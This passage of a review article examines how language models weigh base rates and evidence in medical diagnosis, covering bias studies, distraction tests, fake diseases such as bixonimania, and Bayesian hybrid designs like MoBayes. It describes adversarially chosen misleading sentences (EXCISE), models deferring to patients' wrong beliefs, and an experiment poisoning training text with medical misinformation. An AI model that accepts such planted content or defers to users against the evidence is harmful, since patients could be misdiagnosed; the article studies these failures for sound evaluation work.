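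More recent evidence suggests that some models generate stereotyped patients without race affecting their diagnoses. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) told five models to invent patients who matched the real US distribution, and none did so. They then varied the patient's race in ten emergency cases. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences in how they ranked the main diagnoses, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two, Llama 3.3 four and Grok 3 eight. They ran each version only ten times per model, so the tests could have missed small effects. Earlier research was also mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a study that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial groups.

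*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 cases written so that the patient's sex should make no difference. When the models had to guess the patient's sex, they always chose male for cardiology cases and female for rheumatology cases. When they could decline to guess, GPT-4o mini always declined and the other three usually did.

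The models' lists of five diagnoses for men and women contained different diseases in 58% to 78% of cases, but on average the two lists differed by only about one disease. The lists overlapped less when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' answers, so chance probably explains some of the difference. Comparing two lists for patients of the same sex would show how much.

### Exam questions waste no words

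Exam writers choose details for a reason, so if a question about pneumonia mentions a parrot, the answer is very likely psittacosis. The same inference fails in a clinic, where a patient may mention a parrot just because they own one. A model that has learned from many exam questions may therefore apply the likelihood ratio from those questions to real patients.

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant sentence to questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Some of these sentences used a medical term in a joke, and others described the health of a relative, friend or pet. One question concerned a boy with a urinary infection who had joked that the plot of a novel was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, even though it noted that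 this virus doesn't usually infect the urinary tract.

The irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The average fall was under 4% for proprietary models such as GPT-4o and more than 10% for general-purpose open models. The small losses among the best models suggest that models get better at telling relevant information from irrelevant information as they improve overall, although Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that language models lack the mechanisms to do this.

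An irrelevant detail can lower a model's accuracy much more if someone chooses it to mislead. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to eight irrelevant sentences for each wrong answer to a question, then kept the one that misled it most. The accuracy of nine open models fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. In one case, the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" made Llama 3.1 8B change its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells (two kinds of abnormal blood cell). In its explanation, the model called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

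Irrelevant sentences also raised accuracy when they pointed to the right answer. Four of the models averaged about 65% on the original questions and 78.5% with such a sentence added. This is good evidence that the models were using the sentences as hints, because confusion alone would have lowered accuracy whichever answer they pointed to. A model can therefore get a case right because of an irrelevant sentence.

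Familiar wording can mislead a model in a similar way. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which the usual exam answer is wrong. One describes a patient with no brain who is taking blood thinners, which normally suggest a risk of bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o still answered that a brain bleed was possible. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, while five doctors averaged 66%. The questions were hard for the doctors too, and on 20 of them most doctors answered wrongly.

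Models can also ignore details that should change the diagnosis. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created 5,383 pairs of cases by replacing the decisive findings in a case with findings that pointed to a different disease, leaving most of the rest unchanged. Models often kept the original diagnosis. GPT-5 overlooked the decisive findings altogether in more than 35% of its errors. Making a model less sensitive to every detail would therefore make this problem worse.

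Strong models are now much harder to distract with obviously irrelevant material, though details that sound relevant are harder for them to ignore. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models interpreted medical images alongside unrelated past reports, such as a knee X-ray report. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%.

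### When the patient suggests a diagnosis

Many patients already suspect a particular disease when they ask a chatbot for help. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 exam cases. GPT-4o mini played the patient and answered the tested model's questions over three rounds. The patient described the case neutrally in one version, and in the other believed a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever seemed to support it, without leaving out the rest. The tested model then chose one of four answers.

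| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a patient who believed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 87.2% | 85.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing when the patient held a wrong belief. The patient's belief matched 81% of its mistakes and 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, compared with the third expected if mistakes were random.

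In real life, a patient's suspicion can be evidence. Someone who has had kidney stones may recognise the pain, and the parent of a child with a rare disease may have read more about it than the family doctor. The suspicion's likelihood ratio depends on how often people with the disease suspect it and how often people without it do. In the simulation, every suspicion was wrong, so giving it any weight could only lower a model's score. The patients also never changed their minds, and all the models are now old. The experiment shows that a confident patient can mislead a weak model, but we can't tell from it how much weight a good model should give to a patient's view.

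The same applies to the misleading details that Schmidt and colleagues tested on trainee doctors and ChatGPT, because some of them were clues to another disease. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 58% of the cases without such details, 34% with them at the end and 25% with them at the beginning. The trainees' accuracy fell less, but the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

GPT-4 also did worse when the patient was rude or distrustful. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 50% in one experiment and from 63% to 50% in another. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that it took the behaviour as a symptom. But seeing a similar case earlier in the conversation had no effect on GPT-4, though it misled the trainees. Misleading information seems to have affected GPT-4 only when it was part of the patient's own story.

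### Counting one cause three times

Several details can each be a real clue and still mislead a model if they all reflect the same fact. Suppose 50% of people with a rare blood disease are anaemic, compared with 10% of other patients. Anaemia makes people tired, pale and breathless. If nearly everyone with anaemia has all three symptoms and hardly anyone else has any, each symptom has a likelihood ratio of about 5.

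A patient who has all three is almost certainly anaemic, but anaemia itself only has a likelihood ratio of 5. The second and third symptoms therefore add almost nothing. A model that treats the symptoms as independent will multiply 5 × 5 × 5 and get 125. If 1 in 1,000 patients has the disease, the results are very different:

| What the model counts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the disease |
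|---|---|---|
| One symptom | 5 | 0.5% |
| Three symptoms with a shared cause | About 5 | 0.5% |
| Three symptoms as if independent | 125 | 11% |

However many effects of anaemia the patient reports, together they can't be stronger evidence of the disease than a blood test that proves anaemia, unless some of them also point to the disease in another way. Breathlessness might, for example, if the disease also damaged the lungs.

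Background details can also overlap as evidence. A patient's country of birth, recent travel and crowded housing may all raise the probability of tuberculosis because each makes contact with an infected person more likely. If we already know that the patient shared a room with someone who had tuberculosis, the other details raise the probability much less.

None of the experiments above directly tests whether language models double count in this way. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and Zhang's study of intensive-care patients, in which models usually became less accurate when given their own earlier assessments. Those assessments partly reflected information the models still had, so the models may have counted it twice, or they may have stuck too closely to their first answer. The simulated patients in Zuo's study repeated their beliefs, which added no evidence, but the researchers didn't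 compare one mention with several. To test for double counting directly, researchers could give a model the cause, then add its expected effects one at a time and check whether the probability kept rising.

### Can developers remove the distraction?

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information hardly helps. Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant effect, and in Hong's tests the instruction changed accuracy on the misleading questions by half a point or less. This is unsurprising if a model can call a detail such as a parrot irrelevant and still use it in the diagnosis.

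Other instructions had mixed results. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of the disease's real demographics. In Zuo's simulation, a prompt to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points when the patient held a wrong belief. A prompt to separate facts from opinions lowered accuracy for four of the six models.

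Having a second model make the diagnosis can help more. Zuo and colleagues let each of the six models interview the patient, then gave the transcript to o1-mini for the final diagnosis. This raised accuracy with the misleading patients to between 64% and 76% for every model except GPT-4o, which was already at 74%. But o1-mini scored 85% when it did the interview itself. The researchers suspect that the weaker models' interviews reinforced the patient's belief, so even a better model could not fully correct the error.

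Hong and colleagues instead changed how the model processes the text. Their method finds the sentence that most influences the answer and blocks it if it fits poorly with the rest of the case. In the three models tested, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on questions with a misleading sentence and fell by about 2 points on ordinary questions. Without the check on fit, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 8 to 10 points, because the most influential sentence was often a key finding.

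This method could be risky for rare diseases. In a pneumonia case, a mention of the patient's sick parrot may look like the most out-of-place detail, yet it could be the best clue to the cause. Hong and colleagues did not test rare diseases separately. The method also works only on multiple-choice questions and needs access to the model's internal calculations.

Developers could also remove a patient's race, sex or age before giving the case to the model. Those facts could then no longer affect the diagnosis directly, although other details, such as a pregnancy or a prescription, may still reveal them. But the model would also lose information it needs to choose the right base rate. Polymyalgia rheumatica, for example, is more than a hundred times as common in people aged 70 or over as in people aged 30 to 49. Hansen and colleagues likewise warn against removing all demographic references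 from training text, because models need some of them to learn real differences in risk.

How much hiding a fact reduces a model's accuracy depends on how well the model would have used it. In the earlier example, where women made up 75% of patients, a model that didn't have the patient's sex would overestimate a man's odds twofold and underestimate a woman's by a third. Both errors are smaller than the eightfold underestimate for men that came from the stereotype, but a model that used the correct figure would make neither.

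## What should a system do with diseases it barely knows or that do not exist?

The calculations so far have assumed that the patient's disease is on the program's list and that every disease on the list exists. But the program's makers may have left the disease out, doctors may not have discovered it yet, or the list may include a disease that someone made up.

| Kind of disease | Example | What people have written about it | What a system should do |
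|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but well described | Gaucher disease | Many papers, with established tests | Estimate its probability in the usual way |
| Real but scarcely described | A genetic syndrome known from a dozen patients | A few case reports | Look it up and give a wide range |
| New to medicine | COVID-19 in December 2019 | Nothing, then a few hurried reports | Recognise that no known disease fits well and alert a specialist |
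| Not real | Bixonimania, an eye condition invented in 2024 | Two blog posts and two fake papers | Explain that there is no good evidence for it and look for the real cause of the symptoms |

The last three can be hard to tell apart, because in each case a search finds very little.

### When the answer is not on the list

A program with a fixed list of diseases has to divide 100% of the probability among them. That is why de Dombal's program would have given someone with porphyria a more common diagnosis. Suppose a program covers three diseases, and a patient has a combination of findings that all three seldom cause. The last column shows what happens if the program also allows for "none of these":

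| | Prior | How often it causes these findings | Posterior, three diseases only | Posterior with "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 24% | 7% |
| Disease B | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 2% |
| Disease C | 10% | 1 in 500 | 69% | 19% |
| None of these | 1.5% | 1 in 20 | | 72% |

(In the last column, the priors of A, B and C shrink slightly to make room for the extra 1.5%.)

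The program has only three diseases to choose from, so it gives C a fairly high probability. Hardly anyone with C has these findings, but A and B fit them even worse. If "none of these" is added as an option, it becomes the most likely explanation, and a doctor would have reason to investigate further before treating the patient for C.

Developers may find it hard to estimate how often unlisted diseases cause the findings, but they could look at past patients whose diagnosis turned out not to be on the list and count how many had similar findings. If the figure were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20, the probability of "none of these" would be 21% instead of 72%, so the program should give a range for that probability.

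A diagnosis of "none of these" becomes more likely only if unlisted diseases would explain the findings better than the listed ones do. A poor fit with every listed disease isn't enough, because any detailed description of a patient is improbable. Few people with flu, for example, have a temperature of exactly 38.6°C, a sore left ear and a cough that began on a Tuesday.

A language model can write any disease name, so it isn't restricted to a fixed list. But a prompt that asks for the ten most likely rare diseases restricts it in much the same way, because it leaves no room to answer that none of them fits.

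### How often will a new diagnosis turn up?

A clinic's own records can supply a prior for "none of these". The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next diagnosis is new ≈ diagnoses seen exactly once / total cases

If a clinic has recorded 10,000 cases, and 150 diagnoses appear only once among them, the chance is 150/10,000, or 1.5%.

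This works because each case can be treated in turn as the next patient, with the other 9,999 as the existing records. Its diagnosis would be new only if it appeared exactly once among all 10,000 cases, which is true of 150 of them, or 1.5%. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many diseases exist.

"New" here means new to the clinic's records. Most of the 1.5% would come from known rare diseases that the clinic hadn't seen, and the chance of a disease new to medicine is far smaller. If a program's list comes from a large catalogue instead of the clinic's records, its makers can count how many past patients had a diagnosis missing from the catalogue.

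The estimate assumes that cases are independent, that the mix of diseases stays the same, and that doctors diagnose and label cases correctly. If two doctors use different names for one disease, each name may appear only once and push the estimate up. The estimate is too low if doctors mistake rare diseases for common ones, because the rare diseases then never enter the records.

The estimate assumes that the mix of diseases stays the same, which isn't true in an outbreak. Suppose a new infection brings 300 patients to the clinic in a month. Just before it arrives, the estimate of 1.5% is far too low. Afterwards, the infection counts as one diagnosis seen 300 times, so it adds nothing to the 150 diagnoses seen only once. The estimate falls to 150/10,300, or 1.46%, even though the clinic has just encountered a new disease. A better warning would be a rise in the number of patients who fit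 nothing on the list, especially if they resemble one another. A program that considers each patient separately can't detect that.

### Can a model tell when it is out of its depth?

A system that can't diagnose a case reliably should abstain from diagnosing and instead refer the patient or ask for more information. This works only if the system can identify which of its answers are likely to be right. *One Score, Two Decisions*, published in August 2026, tested this ability in language models on 2,000 patients with confirmed genetic diseases. For each patient, a model received a list of findings and suggested up to five diseases, with its confidence in each. The table shows how often the first answer was right. "Ultra-rare" means fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

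| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical language models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser without genetic data (ranking genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| A program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

These figures overstate the difference between the two groups, because about a third of the cases in the less rare group were of one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1. When every disease counts equally, the difference for the small models shrinks to between twofold and sixfold.

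Abstaining when unsure couldn't make the small models useful. A model that is right in 4.6% of 1,000 ultra-rare cases has 46 right answers. If it answers only the 100 cases it is surest of, at most 46% of those answers can be right, even if its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In general, the highest possible accuracy is the overall accuracy divided by the share of cases answered, up to 100%.

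In practice, the small models did much worse than that. For four of them, the answers given with the highest confidence were right only 2% to 18% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was so uniformly confident that its highest-confidence group contained 92% of the cases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was good at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but it had too few right answers for this to help much. The average probability of the words it wrote was misleading on ultra-rare diseases, because it tended to be higher for wrong answers.

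DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in more than three-quarters of the 10% of ultra-rare cases in which it was most confident. However, it often gave many cases the same confidence, and that figure is based on ranking correct answers first in every tie. With ties broken at random, only one of the three DeepSeek configurations in the study met the 50% target.

For the profile-matching program, the gap between the top two scores was a much better sign of a correct answer than the top score itself. A patient with many recorded findings scores highly on many diseases, so a high top score may only reflect a long record. Top scores of 50 and 49 give hardly any reason to prefer the first disease, whereas 20 and 12 show a clear lead. When the researchers selected the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the highest top scores, 46% of the answers were right, compared with 81% when they selected the tenth with the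 largest gaps. These percentages may be much too high, because one person's account created nearly all the patient records and that person also wrote many of the disease profiles. Under the strictest correction for this overlap, accuracy in the selected tenth was only 12%.

The gap between the top two scores is a poor way to detect that the right disease is missing from the list. Scores of 3 and 1 may give a clear winner, but both are so low that the patient may have something else. Every patient in the study had a disease the program covered, so the researchers tested for missing answers on other tasks, such as matching scientific claims to the papers that support them. When they removed the right papers for some claims, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that nothing relevant was left. A diagnostic system may therefore need one measure of whether its first answer is right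 and another of whether the right answer is on the list at all.

The researchers wanted to separate the effect of rarity from that of sparse training text, but nobody outside the companies that build these models can easily count how often each disease appears in that text. They used the number of cases in their own collection as a stand-in. Among diseases with the same number of cases, about 95% of the difference between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. This suggests that rarity matters by itself, but a more closely matched comparison had only 13 pairs of diseases, and the number of cases is a crude measure of training text. An earlier study, RareArena, found no decline in accuracy with prevalence and linked accuracy to the number of papers that mention a disease. However, its cases came from published reports, so even its rarest diseases had been written up.

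How to fix a missed rare disease depends on why the model missed it. If the model lacks information about the disease, it needs a database or the relevant papers. If it has that information but ranks the disease low because few people have it, it may be applying the base rate correctly. In that case, it needs information about whether the patient comes from a clinic where such diseases are more common.

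### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how text from the web ends up in language models. The disease supposedly gave people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids from looking at screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

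Anyone who read the preprints could have spotted the hoax. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher who made up the disease explained that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university and its city don't exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up.

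Chatbots were soon presenting the condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000.

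Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens. The chatbot was right to rank common conditions ahead of a supposedly rare one. The same process would help someone with a real rare disease, but here it led to a disease with a true base rate of zero.

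Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Enough matching symptoms can substantially raise a base rate of one in 90,000, and the fake papers supplied the symptoms too. A program that gave every unfamiliar disease a prior of zero would have avoided this error, but it could never have diagnosed COVID-19.

Other researchers cited the preprints, and one peer-reviewed paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal later retracted that paper, and the preprint server took down both preprints. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the disease look more credible to language models, although it added no evidence that anyone had the disease.

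Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania as probably made up, then treated it as real a few days later. Bixonimania is no longer a good test of whether a model can recognise a fake disease, because the hoax is now so well known that a model could reject the name just because it has learned about the experiment. The published replies also show that chatbots could be fooled, but not how often.

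### Fabricated terms in a prompt

A false disease can also reach a model through the user's question, for example through a typing error in a patient's notes. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes that each contained one fabricated test, sign or disease, and counted how often six models accepted the fabrication and elaborated on it. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, one of the models described the invented "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

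The models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect, so random word choice does not explain the errors.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted fabricated terms in 65% of runs, but in only 7.67% when the prompt included an instruction designed to prevent this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the instruction and better with it.

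Whether the question invites doubt seems to matter a great deal. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA" for a species they didn't know. GPT-5 answered "NA" 97.5% of the time, while the worst model, a small version of Llama, did so 8% of the time. This task was easier than Omar's because each question was about the name itself. In a patient's case, the false term is one detail among many, and the question is usually about something else.

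Polished writing can also make a falsehood more persuasive. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical advice.

Every vignette in Omar's 2025 study contained a fabrication, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. Such a model would also reject real diseases known from only a dozen patients. A warning that makes a model less likely to accept the invented Helkand disease is useful only if the model still accepts those real diseases. A fairer test would include some real but obscure terms to check this.

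### Telling a new disease from a false one

The first reports of a real disease often look much like the evidence for bixonimania. There are only a few papers, which may not have been reviewed yet, and reference works don't mention the disease. If a system requires more evidence than this to avoid accepting hoaxes, it will also miss new diseases.

Counting papers doesn't help much, because they may all depend on one source. The two bixonimania preprints and the paper that cited them contained no real cases of the disease. A new disease has much stronger support when several hospitals have each seen it in their own patients, even if there are only a few reports. Early reports of COVID-19 soon had this kind of support, because laboratories in different countries could test for the same virus.

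Checking sources would easily have exposed bixonimania because the confession was in the methods section, but a careful forger would leave that out. Programs can also compare a model's answers with a database of accepted medical facts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which adding 0.001% medical misinformation to the training text increased a model's harmful answers without lowering its scores on standard tests. A check against a medical database caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. But a disease discovered last month won't be in the database, so the check would tend to reject it along with the fakes.

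Retrieval means searching for relevant documents before answering, so a model can use information missing from its training text. It is the most promising approach for real diseases with little coverage. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, the program that consulted disease profiles found more ultra-rare diseases than any of the small language models, though its lead over the best of them disappeared under the strictest correction for overlapping records. Retrieval can also find a retraction published after the model was trained. But a search in May 2024 would have found the fake preprints, so retrieval without source checking can make a model more confident in a hoax.

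A system that abstains from a diagnosis doesn't have to decide whether the disease is real. It can report that the symptoms don't fit any well-supported diagnosis and recommend a specialist. For a patient with a new infection, that may be enough to start an investigation, and a patient who has read about bixonimania may find out what is really wrong. If a paper describes a possible match, the system can mention the paper, state how many patients it covers and whether anyone else has confirmed its findings, and leave the doctor to judge. Treating the patient for that specific disease requires much stronger evidence.

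However, abstention can fail some patients more than others. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, the profile-matching program's gap marked no answers as reliable for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings. The program's first answer was right for 19.4% of them, not much lower than the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. People at a first appointment usually have few recorded findings, so a system could abstain on most of them even when its suggestions would be useful.

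Doctors may also misread a missing answer. *One Score, Two Decisions* cites a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model, apparently because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A system that abstains should therefore state that it could not reach a diagnosis and that this does not make serious disease less likely.

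## How can a system be built to keep base rates and evidence apart?

When a language model names a disease, its answer doesn't show how common it assumed the disease to be or how much weight it gave each finding. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell which of the two to correct. De Dombal's program avoided this problem in the 1970s by storing both as numbers in tables, but staff had to enter the findings in a fixed form. In newer designs, a language model handles the conversation and a separate program calculates the probabilities.

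*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of this design. In MoBayes, the language model only turns the patient's words into findings from a fixed list and phrases the questions. It has no access to the probabilities. A separate module holds a prior for each disease and a table of how often each disease produces each finding.

### One turn of the conversation

Suppose a patient has a headache and the program knows of three causes. All the figures here are invented.

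| | Tension headache | Migraine | Bleeding around the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 60% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| How often the pain throbs on one side | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| How often the pain peaks within a minute | 5% | 5% | 90% |

To choose a question, the module first measures its uncertainty as entropy, where p is the probability of each disease and the sum runs over all of them:

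H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 when one disease is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Here it is 1.01 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The question about throbbing has an expected gain of 0.39 bits, and the question about how fast the pain peaked has an expected gain of 0.02 bits. The module therefore picks the question about throbbing, and the language model phrases it.

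The patient replies, "I think so." The language model records this as "yes" with the label "uncertain", which the program converts to a confidence, c, of 0.5. The module then multiplies the probability of each disease by

c × P(yes, given the disease) + (1 − c)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. When c is 1, this is the ordinary Bayes' rule, and when c is close to 0, the answer changes almost nothing. Here the probability of migraine rises from 39.5% to 52%. A firm "yes" would have raised it to 84%.

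After at least 12 questions, the module diagnoses the most probable disease as soon as its probability reaches a set threshold. If no disease has reached the threshold when the questions run out, the module makes no diagnosis.

Information gain can be a poor way to choose questions about dangerous diseases. At the 1% threshold from the earlier headache example, only asking whether the pain peaked quickly could change the advice, because a "yes" would raise the chance of a bleed to 8%. That question has low information gain because a bleed is so unlikely that finding out whether the patient has one hardly reduces the total uncertainty.

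A program could instead rank questions by how much their answers would improve the decision. Suppose catching a bleed does 100 units of good and an unnecessary trip does 1 unit of harm. Asking how fast the pain peaked then gains 0.4 units per patient, while asking about throbbing gains nothing. MoBayes doesn't weigh harm when it ranks questions, although with at least 12 questions it may still ask how fast the pain peaked.

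### Results for common and rare diseases

Kesmen and colleagues filled the tables by counting findings in about a million synthetic patient records from DDXPlus, a public collection covering 49 diseases. They then tested MoBayes on other patients from the collection, with a language model playing each patient. With the small GPT-5.4-nano as its language model, MoBayes put the right disease first in 78% of 50 cases. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 60% when it ran the whole interview itself.

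Prompting a model to follow Bayes' rule worked less well than doing the calculation. In a larger set of 100 cases, GPT-5.4-nano scored 60% when prompted to reason with priors and likelihood ratios, compared with 82% for MoBayes. But MoBayes had tables drawn from the same collection as the patients, an advantage it would not have in a real clinic.

A further experiment removed that advantage. GPT-5.4 wrote the tables for 18 diseases and also supplied the test patients' symptom patterns. MoBayes then scored 70%, about the same as GPT-5.4 alone (72%) and better than GPT-5.4-nano alone (52%). When Google's Gemini 3.1 supplied the symptom patterns instead, MoBayes fell to 52%, partly because its tables lacked many of those patients' findings. Separating the calculation from the conversation seems to help a small model use a better model's knowledge, but it can't make up for tables that don't fit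 the patients.

Kesmen and colleagues also divided the 49 diseases into thirds by how common they were in the records:

| Diseases | Patients | MoBayes | GPT-5.4 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 most common | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| 17 in the middle | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| 16 rarest | 13 | 69% | 54% |

GPT-5.4 was right about equally often for the rarest and the most common diseases, while MoBayes was 21 points less accurate on the rarest. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that GPT-5.4 gets much worse on rare diseases while MoBayes holds steady. MoBayes did do better on the rarest diseases, but it diagnosed only nine patients correctly to GPT-5.4's seven, and "rare" here means rare among these 49.

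Raising the threshold from 20% to 95% increased the accuracy of MoBayes's diagnoses from 81% to 88% but reduced the share of patients who received one from 96% to 64%. Diagnoses with a probability of at least 95% should be right at least 95% of the time, but MoBayes fell short of that with five of the six language models that the researchers tried as its interface.

One likely reason for this overconfidence is that MoBayes treats findings as independent once the disease is known, so it can count overlapping evidence twice. In one published conversation, it asked whether the patient smoked and later whether they used to smoke, and updated the probabilities after each answer. False findings also contributed. About half of the wrong diagnoses came from conversations in which it had recorded more than two symptoms that the patient didn't have.

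### What flat priors would do in a clinic

For the DDXPlus tests, Kesmen and colleagues set each prior to the disease's frequency in the records, so the most common disease started out about 200 times as probable as the rarest. In another test, based on exam cases, they used flat priors, so every disease started out equally probable.

In a separate run on DDXPlus, accuracy was 70% with both kinds of prior. Flat priors raised accuracy on the rarest third of diseases from 62% to 77% and lowered it on the middle third from 76% to 65%. Each change amounts to two patients. The same set-up had scored 78% in the main test, a difference of four patients, so the two-patient changes may be due to chance.

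The test also made flat priors look safer than they are. It had 13 patients with diseases from the rarest third and 20 with diseases from the most common third, a far more even mix than a clinic would see.

Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients with a certain complaint have a rare disease and the rest have a common one. A pattern of answers occurs in 80% of patients with the rare disease and 2% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 40. A program with flat priors, which treat the two diseases as equally likely beforehand, would give everyone with this pattern a 98% chance of having the rare disease, when the true figure is 4%. If it made a diagnosis at 90% or above, it would diagnose the rare disease in 208 people and be wrong about 200 of them. With the correct prior, it would keep asking questions or abstain, and a doctor could then order a test.

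MoBayes's tests could not show the full extent of such false alarms, because every patient had one of the listed diseases. A real clinic also sees people with minor complaints that aren't in the tables, and people with nothing wrong.

### When the language model supplies the probabilities

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, also choose questions by information gain, but they get the probabilities from the language model. It names five possible diseases and rates its confidence in each from 0.1 to 1. It then writes questions to separate the leading disease from the other four, and one more to look for diseases that aren't on the list. For each question, it imagines a "yes" and a "no" and produces a new list for each. The program scores the question as follows:

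score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × difference between the two lists + 0.15 × evenness of the confidence ratings

The second term favours questions whose answers point to unrelated kinds of disease. The third is meant to stop the program from settling on one disease too soon.

This method handles base rates poorly. Ratings can't go below 0.1, so they can't express a chance of 1 in 1,000. If the model adds a new disease halfway through the conversation, the program gives it the average probability of those already listed. With five on the list, that is 20%, however rare the disease is. Wong and colleagues note that developers could build medical knowledge into the priors, but in their tests they gave all the diseases equal priors.

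MedClarify also gives the two imagined answers equal weight when it calculates information gain. In the headache example, only about 5% of patients would say that the pain peaked within a minute. Giving that answer a 50% chance produces an expected gain of −0.13 bits, which implies that asking the question would increase uncertainty, but a correctly calculated expected gain can never be negative.

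MedClarify still improved on a model that chose its own questions. In 469 published cases and exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B started with little more than the patient's age, sex and main symptom. MedClarify raised the model's accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points and reduced the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 37 points to 16. The patients were simulated and gave clear answers. Wong and colleagues did not report separate results for rare diseases. MedClarify's accuracy can't be compared directly with MoBayes's because the cases and models were different.

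### Suggesting rare diseases to a larger model

A program can't calculate the probability of a disease it never considers. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) describe RareScale, which they developed at the healthcare company Curai Health. It uses a small model to suggest rare diseases to a larger one. To train the small model, they used an expert system descended from INTERNIST-I to simulate patients with 575 rare diseases, then had language models turn those cases into conversations.

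The small model reads a new conversation and suggests up to five rare diseases. The larger model makes its own list before considering the suggestions, then chooses a final five and can reject every suggestion. In conversations written by GPT-4o, this raised GPT-4o's top-5 accuracy from 56.8% to 74.4%, but its top-1 accuracy only from 28.7% to 33.1%. When GPT-4o suggested the rare diseases itself, top-5 accuracy fell to 52.7%, so prompting it to think of rare diseases was not enough.

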